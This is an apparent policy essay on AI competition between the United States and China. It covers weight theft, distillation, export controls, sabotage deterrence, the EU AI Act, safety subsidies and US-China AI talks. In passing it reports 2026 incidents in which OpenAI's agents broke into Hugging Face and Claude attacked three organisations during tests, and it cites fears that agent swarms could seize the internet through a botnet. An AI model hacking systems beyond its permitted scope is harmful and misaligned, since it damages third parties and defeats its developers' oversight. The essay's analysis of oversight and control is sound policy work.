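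Companies have adopted some measures against the theft of model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief would need 200 days to copy it undetected. Anthropic said its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, the biggest threats to a country's lead in AI. Stronger measures slow research by making it harder for staff to work with the models.

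Distillation is harder to prevent, because the copier uses the model much as a customer would. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a heavy user, so the company has to look for patterns across accounts. Developers can also check customers' identities and hide the model's full reasoning. The reasoning is especially useful for training a copy, but hiding it makes the model's answers harder for honest users to check, and safety researchers need the same kind of data.

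The US government has done less. Feith reports that the White House published a memo on distillation in April 2026 but had taken no action against the practice by June. A proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign companies that copy models and share warnings with American developers. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send some closed models' weights abroad, but the November rule removed that requirement. The requirement would have done little to prevent theft, because anyone stealing weights would have ignored it.

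In 2026 the administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Such restrictions can hurt allies too, whose testing bodies temporarily lost access to new American models.

### China's controls on its own technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model overseas but not one that lets foreigners use it through a website or app. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to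 prevent misuse.

The list is only a draft, but exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The exemptions may keep the immediate effect on foreign users small. For example, a hospital that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it. But if Beijing later licensed new releases more strictly, countries that had built services on Chinese models could lose access to better versions.

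China has already used its control over other supplies to limit American policy. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to extend its blacklist automatically to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, then shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate. China had just announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need. Each side can therefore retaliate against the other's controls, and a small country that depends on both has little say in the outcome.

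### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed a much more forceful approach. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, while a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it finishes, first through spying and covert disruption and, if that failed, by attacking the data centres. In their view, this threat would deter states from trying to rush ahead.

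Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. They believe it already describes the relationship between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about what would trigger sabotage, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms.

The threat works only if rivals are likely to notice a project in time and able to stop it. Suppose a secret project costs 20 and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 100, so its expected value is 30. If rivals have an 80% chance of noticing it and a 70% chance of stopping it once they do, they stop it 56% of the time. Its expected value is then 0.44 × 50 − 20 = 2, so going ahead is still slightly better than giving up. These invented numbers leave out any wider retaliation, which would strengthen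 deterrence but also make war more likely.

Detection may be harder than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Progress may also come from a better method that needs no new buildings. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND analysts doubted that a government could recognise the right moment to act or be confident that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information, since nuclear powers also lived with unclear limits. That is true, but a government could misjudge a rival's AI project much more easily than it could mistakenly believe that nuclear missiles had landed.

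Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come first, in peacetime, on the basis of disputed intelligence. This difference weakens the comparison between the two. The targeted state might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its economy and strike back, perhaps at other infrastructure.

A closer precedent is sabotage of nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without ending Iran's enrichment of uranium. Sabotage can delay a project, but the Iraqi case suggests that it can also drive the project into secrecy, where outsiders cannot check its safety.

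### Does holding a rival back make it more careful?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's safety depends on its known lead divided by enmity, so a control that slows rivals can cancel its own benefit if it also increases enmity. For example, if a control raises the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6. A control that raised enmity by a smaller proportion than the lead would make the leader safer, at least if the leader used the extra time for safety.

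The model is less reassuring about the rival because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A trailing company can also release an AI system that is less capable but still dangerous. A shortage of chips may keep that company from running risky experiments because it lacks the computing power, but it may also lead the company to cut work that brings in no revenue. Business Today reported that the controls had pushed many Chinese firms towards serving customers and away from long-term research, and safety research could easily suffer in the same way. However, experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weak.

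Nobody seems to have measured how the controls have affected Chinese safety practices. The 17 Chinese companies made their voluntary pledges after the controls began, so there was some public movement towards caution despite scarcity. But the pledges are weak evidence of what the companies do when a deadline approaches.

Some of these tools are much more likely than others to make a rival more hostile. Protecting model weights deprives China of nothing it could openly claim a right to, and it also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. Chip controls do large and visible harm to a whole industry, so Beijing is more likely to see them as an attempt to keep China weak no matter how it behaves. Sabotage would give China the most reason to hide its work and hurry. A government that wants extra time for safety should therefore start by securing its own models, which it can do without anyone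 else's agreement.

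## How can cautious countries stay competitive without racing?

Most countries have no frontier models to protect and little power to slow the United States or China. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that these countries could still eventually gain more from AI than the country that first builds the most advanced system, if they limit the harm AI does. AI will cause accidents, help criminals and displace workers, so Jackson argues that a country should aim for the largest net benefit, which is what remains after subtracting this harm.

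*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, lists five races. Countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, to use AI throughout the economy, to supply the AI that others build on, and to turn AI into military power. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which countries have to avoid. Jackson finds that American and Chinese strategy documents barely treat managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. The EU puts safety at the centre of its approach but does not present it as a way to compete.

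Jackson describes four futures between human extinction and boundless abundance. In the mildest, incidents are small and mostly hurt whoever caused them. In the next, they cancel out most of AI's benefits. In the third, the harm slightly exceeds the benefits, and incidents often spread to other companies and countries. In the worst, the harm far exceeds the benefits, and a state that cannot protect itself may not survive. Resilience helps in all four, but in the mildest it only improves an already good result.

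A country that never tried to reach the frontier also avoids the expense, which in the United States is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it can learn from the leader's mistakes. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner still overtakes it with costs only 5% lower.

This works because costs nearly equal benefits in the two middle futures. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 97, the winner nets 3 a year and a runner-up with 5% lower costs nets 7.85. A runner-up that starts two years late would then catch up in total net benefit a little over three years after the winner started. If the winner's costs were only 20, the two would net 80 and 81 a year, and catching up would take 162 years.

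### When does the later adopter overtake?

A large difference in resilience can make up for a late start, even when AI's benefits clearly exceed its harms. Suppose country A gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40% of it to incidents. Country B starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 20%. By the end of year eight, A has netted 60 a year for eight years and B has netted 80 a year for six, so both have a total of 480, and B is ahead from then on.

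| | A's yearly net gain | B's yearly net gain | When B catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 80 | Year 8 |
| B starts four years late instead of two | 60 | 80 | Year 16 |
| A's incidents also cost B 10 a year from the start | 60 | 70 | Year 16 |
| A's incidents also cost B 20 a year from the start | 60 | 60 | Never |
| The head start lifts A's yearly gain to 135 | 81 | 80 | Never |

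This conclusion depends on the assumption that a head start doesn't increase the leader's later gains. If it raises A's yearly gain by a third or more, B never catches up. A head start could do this by helping A attract the best engineers, win customers who find it hard to switch, or use its AI to speed up research. But knowledge also spreads, and followers can buy last year's AI capabilities for a fraction of the original price.

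Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, which suggests that a head start in ordinary models doesn't last long. That may change as AI does more of the work of improving AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the belief in an overwhelming, lasting advantage itself drives an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

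Scenarios in which AI incidents spread across borders are a problem for Jackson's argument, because that is when resilience is most valuable. In these scenarios, a neighbour's carelessness harms a careful country even before that country has much AI of its own. Its defences need to work against damage from abroad as well as from its own mistakes.

### Does power follow invention or diffusion?

Economic history suggests that an inventor's early lead often doesn't last. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through its industries. In the late 19th century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s,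 Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Ding attributes the difference largely to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a factory or an office, and institutions that connect them with researchers and employers. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told a US Senate committee that China looked much weaker on this measure than on innovation. Ding wrote in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) that the United States was preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should be preparing for a marathon of diffusion.

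It is hard to tell who is winning that marathon. Microsoft estimates that a larger share of Americans than of Chinese people use AI, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* calculates from those estimates that China has more working-age users, 150 million against 58 million. Ding's theory is about how thoroughly companies in each industry use a technology, and the number of people who have tried a chatbot is a poor measure of that.

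Critics accept much of the history but doubt how well it guides policy. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that people can often identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Its benefits may also take decades to appear, longer than most politicians plan for. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want a clearer account of which institutions help, worked out in advance rather than inferred from the countries that succeeded. They also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back.

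That last question matters most for countries without frontier developers. A factory could keep running a steam engine it had bought even after a dispute with the manufacturer's government, but the supplier of a closed AI model can cut off access overnight. Ding's cases also involve large industrial powers. Engineers used machine tools and computers to build better ones, but AI may come to do the research itself. Still, Ding's argument gives a cautious country a reason to spend on adoption, which does not require a frontier laboratory. Jackson adds that Ding's strategy covers what diffusion needs but not the incidents that successful diffusion would bring.

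### What can countries without frontier laboratories do?

Governments have spent heavily on computing and chips, with mixed results.

| Programme | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany and the EU | €500 million, half from each | Opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| Isambard-AI supercomputer, UK | £225 million | Opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips |
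| Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, Canada | C$2 billion over five years | Includes up to C$240 million for the developer Cohere to buy computing in Canada |
| Rapidus chip factory, Japan | About ¥1.7 trillion committed by 2025 | Produced prototype advanced transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027 |

Public compute on this scale is far too small to compete with the largest American companies. JUPITER has less than 4% as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Public compute is much more useful for safety research and for adapting existing models. For example, University College London and Bangor University worked with Nvidia, using Isambard-AI to adapt one of the company's open models to reason in Welsh.

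These machines reduce dependence on foreign companies without ending it. Both supercomputers use American chips, and Cohere planned to use a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. But a government that owns its chips can keep using them during a dispute, when a foreign cloud provider could cut off its access.

Countries can take on larger projects by pooling money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. The plan also needs substantial private money, and member states have to agree on where to put the data centres.

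Building a national frontier model is probably the weakest use of a medium-sized country's money. Training costs have been rising so fast that a government that spent $300 million on a frontier model would need around $3.7 billion to train a new one two years later. A smaller public model can still be worthwhile. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Its training data and methods are open to inspection, which may matter more to a hospital or a court than having the most capable model.

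Most companies will want access to better foreign models, and governments have few ways to guarantee it. Britain has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these agreements are not legally binding and could not have overridden the American government's restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models in 2026. A stronger arrangement would combine a contract with a tested fallback, such as an open-weight model on domestic servers. Nobody could withdraw the fallback, and many businesses could tolerate it being some months behind.

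Some countries could in principle trade a continued supply of chipmaking equipment and materials for continued access to AI models. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals those machines need. But cutting off supply would hurt their own companies, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over their sale too.

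Testing AI models is a cheaper way for a country to gain influence than building them. The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, less than the cost of developing a single leading model, and developers have given it early access to their systems because its findings are useful to them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with such institutes work together on guidelines for AI that automates AI research. A group of institutes might be harder to shut out than one, but the UK's experience shows that access still depends partly on American consent.

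Ding's argument points most directly to skills and procurement. A British programme aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, and by January 2026 it had delivered about a million AI courses, some under 20 minutes long. A short course may help an accountant write better prompts, but it won't produce the engineers who can rebuild an accounting department's software around AI. That takes years of technical education and employers willing to reorganise.

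A government can also create demand by being the first customer. In November 2025, Britain promised £100 million to buy chips from domestic start-ups if the chips met an agreed standard. A health service could do the same for AI tools, requiring independent tests and a manual fallback in every contract. This would give suppliers a reason to make safer products without banning the sale of other products. However, officials might choose a bad standard and keep paying for products that nobody else wants.

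### Is the EU's AI Act a burden or a source of leverage?

The EU has few frontier AI developers, but American developers want access to its market. The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, run its own tests on their models and require them to reduce risks. It can also fine them or make them withdraw a model from the EU.

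The European Commission prefers to start enforcing the AI Act with technical meetings. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases in which talking is not enough. The Commission's AI Office had already held such meetings for a year, and most of the relevant developers had signed the voluntary code of practice.

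Leverage of this kind depends on market size. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year worldwide, including $6 billion (20%) from the EU. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $900 million, so the company has good reason to stay and obey the law. If a country with only 1% of its sales ($300 million) passed the same law, the company might leave. Small cautious countries therefore gain from adopting common rules, as EU members have.

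Even the EU can lose access to products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about data protection rather than the AI Act, but European companies lost access either way. On Ding's theory, such delays do more damage than the lack of a European frontier laboratory.

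The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are now testing how far the Act reaches. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the formal investigations expected in December could slip to January. The Commission said only that it was studying the companies' replies.

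The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing this in October. If the companies are right, the EU can control what they sell in Europe but has much less say over the tests they run before selling anything.

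Enforcement also needs people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

#### What the rules cost

The Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or operates inside a medical device, fall more heavily on European companies. The EU postponed these rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

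According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay came partly because companies needed technical standards to turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law also tightened regulation by banning further uses of AI and giving the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

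Estimates of the cost vary widely because they count different things. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) puts the total at €31 billion. Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association whose members would save money if the EU loosened the rules. An American think tank had published the same total in 2021, and the researchers who studied the cost for the Commission objected that the think tank had greatly overstated how much AI the AI Act would cover.

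The Commission's 2021 assessment estimated that making a typical €170,000 high-risk AI system comply would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and checking it another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of its price. A company without a quality management system might also have to spend up to €330,000 to create one. A large manufacturer would already have such a system, but a start-up might not, and the expense could ruin it.

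These are forecasts, and most of the high-risk rules have yet to apply. The closest measured evidence comes from the EU's 2018 privacy law. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after it took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. Lawmakers may have intended some of that reduction, since companies that keep less personal data have less to lose in a breach. But the finding suggests that rules on using technology can slow its spread.

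The EU's choice therefore makes some economic sense. Its duties on frontier models mostly fall on foreign companies that can afford them, while its high-risk duties fall on the domestic businesses whose use of AI the EU wants to encourage. People lose from the delay if a faulty system rejects them for a job or a benefit before the protections begin.

### How can governments make safety cheaper?

A government can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution by paying for some of the precautions or by making carelessness more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model of developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety to show that the effect depends on exactly what the government pays for.

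In the model, p is a developer's performance, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and on safety. α and β measure how much extra compute helps each, and A and B are the starting productivity of each kind of work. The crucial number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

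Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of it for both purposes. If α and β are both 0.5 and each developer doubles both amounts, the odds of safety rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. In that case, a cautious government that subsidises compute for everyone could increase the danger.

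Jensen and colleagues did not model a subsidy for safety alone, but their equations can be used to calculate its effect if safety compute has its own price. The table gives results for two identical developers who would lose as much from a disaster as they would gain from winning, with A = 10, B = 1 and a starting price of 1.

| Probability of disaster | No subsidy | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
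|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 26.9% | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| θ = 1.5 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 9.3% |

The two rows start at different values because of the units chosen, so only differences within a row are meaningful. Subsidising safety compute reduces the danger in both cases, but subsidising all compute helps in one and does harm in the other, because developers spend much of the saving on performance.

Public research can have the same effect as the safety subsidy. In these equations, published methods that made every developer's safety work 41% more productive would reduce the danger as much as halving the price of safety compute. Foreign rivals could use the methods too, which helps because a rival's disaster hurts everyone. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and partners, including its Canadian counterpart, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The fund is tiny compared with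 the industry's spending, but the results are free to use.

#### Whom should a government subsidise?

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only the more careful developer can backfire. The subsidy may push a less careful rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added danger. In many of their cases, it is safer to subsidise the developer who worries less about disaster, because that developer then feels less pressure to race.

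Helping the careful side works more reliably when its rival wrongly thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A very large subsidy to one developer also works, since the others can't compete and the winner has room to be safe. But that result assumes a prize of fixed size, and a developer who always gains from better performance might spend the money on going faster. The conclusions come from computer solutions at many chosen settings rather than from proofs, so there may be exceptions.

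In practice, safety subsidies are also hard to target because a developer can relabel ordinary research as safety work. Some genuine safety work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, also improves capabilities. Governments could limit the problem by paying for specific results, such as an outside test or a published method for detecting deception, instead of reimbursing whatever a company calls safety.

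#### Can a developer add safety without slowing down?

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that divides its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The developer can expand safety research without slowing capability research by giving customers less compute. In the baseline scenario, customers lose about two months' worth of the service they would normally receive during the takeoff period. If most of the extra safety work happens early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

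This is encouraging for a country that fears being overtaken, because the developer still reaches each level of capability on its original date. None of the other rules Gan tested at that cost, including ones that slowed capability research, did better by more than about one percentage point. As in Gan's model of racing laboratories, the percentages describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

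The customers who lose services include businesses that the country needs for diffusion, so the measure does make the country less competitive. Taking compute from capability research can also involve a smaller loss. In the model, this happens when research uses more than about 64% of compute. At one frontier laboratory, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. A government with such a company on its territory might do better to ask for slower research instead.

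#### Shared tests and liability

Testing costs less when countries accept one another's results. If ten governments each required their own $1 million test of the same model, the developer would pay $10 million. If they all accepted a single test, it would pay about $1 million. The saving matters most to small companies. Joint testing can also find problems that one country would miss. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, testing bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages and found the models' safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. However, an error in a shared test would go unnoticed in every country that relied on it.

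Liability rules make developers pay for harm to others. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident by five percentage points. The safeguard saves $5 million on average, but a developer that would bear only a fifth of the damage saves $1 million and won't buy it. If the law made the developer pay half of the damage, it would save $2.5 million and buy the safeguard. A $1.2 million grant would also be enough, but taxpayers would pay for it.

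The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat imports and domestic products alike, so they do not cause a careful European company to lose sales at home to a careless foreign one. Liability protects much less against the largest dangers. A company cannot pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns is worth, and Jackson warns that insurers may struggle to price AI risks, as they did with terrorism after 2001. Liability also cannot compensate people for a disaster caused by a foreign developer that sells nothing in their country.

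## Can rivals be held to the same safety rules?

A country's courts have little power over a foreign developer that sells nothing there, but its government and the developer's can still agree on a common limit. In the first invented game, in which two states each choose to be careful or fast, a careful state scores only 17 if its rival is fast. A rule that slows both states removes this disadvantage, because neither falls behind, and each scores 47.5.

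Each state would still be tempted to cheat. One that secretly goes fast while its rival stays careful gets 68. Detection deters cheating only if the rival responds. Suppose the rival has a probability q of noticing in time and speeding up too, which would leave both with 35. The cheating state then expects 68 − 33q, so cheating is worthwhile only if q is below about 62%. If a state caught cheating also loses 30 through sanctions, that threshold falls to about 33%.

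States also need a reason to join, and a state that is behind may not have one. If a limit kept states in their current positions, so that the leader won 80% of the time, the follower would get 0.95 × 20 = 19 under the limit but 35 in an even race. The leader would get 76 instead of 35, so it could give the follower something worth more than 16, such as access to chips, and still be better off.

The last requirement is a limit that outsiders can measure. Gan's common rule restricts the share of compute that laboratories spend on capability research, which is hard to see from outside. The total compute in a training run is easier to check, but a limit on it would have to fall over time because better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

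### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay contains the most prominent recent plan for common limits. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
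2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. That month Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three would mainly let outsiders see what a company is doing, and only the last two would slow it down. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

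Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its modest restraint. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its training delay and 14-day waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted worse to a longer delay.

### Should a leading company set the pace?

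In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and it wanted the government to require practices it had already adopted. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who earn far less than the Anthropic staff they work alongside will, on Karpf's account, eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them well they will depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

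This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one to the legally required evaluators that Amodei proposed two months later. A government could charge the companies a fee, choose the evaluators itself and bar them for a year or two from joining any company they had inspected. The government would also be wise to consult companies that stand to lose from the rules, since Anthropic's rivals have good reason to point out anything that favours Anthropic.

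Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce, or how fast they improve it, can break American antitrust law even if they mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The courts have reason to be wary of such agreements, because companies can also collude against safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

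Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If Congress set safety limits, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt from antitrust law a narrow agreement on safety limits, supervised by officials, that did not cover prices or customers. Each company is still free to slow down on its own.

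### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a common American rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with six companies on 29 September. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

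| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's developers and operators | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
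| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed |

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team could overrule such executives, though it would still answer to the same shareholders.

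The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the incentive to race remains. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

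So far there is little to judge the accord by. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the clearest step beyond internal checks, but the company promised them before the accord existed. No Chinese developer signed, so even if every signatory complied fully, American companies would not learn whether their Chinese rivals were being careful.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A planned second round never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

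Contacts resumed when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson said the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University pointed out that this shifted the focus from limits on either state's conduct to terrorists and criminals, whom both governments fear.

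In July the US and Chinese governments were planning AI talks ahead of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the American side. Asia Times (2026) quoted a Chinese columnist, Chen Xia, who expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on chips or technology.

Xi's visit in late September produced two commitments, which both governments published. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts:

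| | White House fact sheet | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident hotline | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages nearly match except in their name for AI, which is useful because governments often describe the same meeting differently. But neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the office that would respond. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

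Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved one made by AI.

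In its own account of the meeting, China's foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit. It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange separately from the leaders' meeting.

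Chen's prediction has held up fairly well. The incident channel could still be valuable, since a call from Washington to Beijing might stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But the governments have not agreed to any limit on how fast either may develop AI. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

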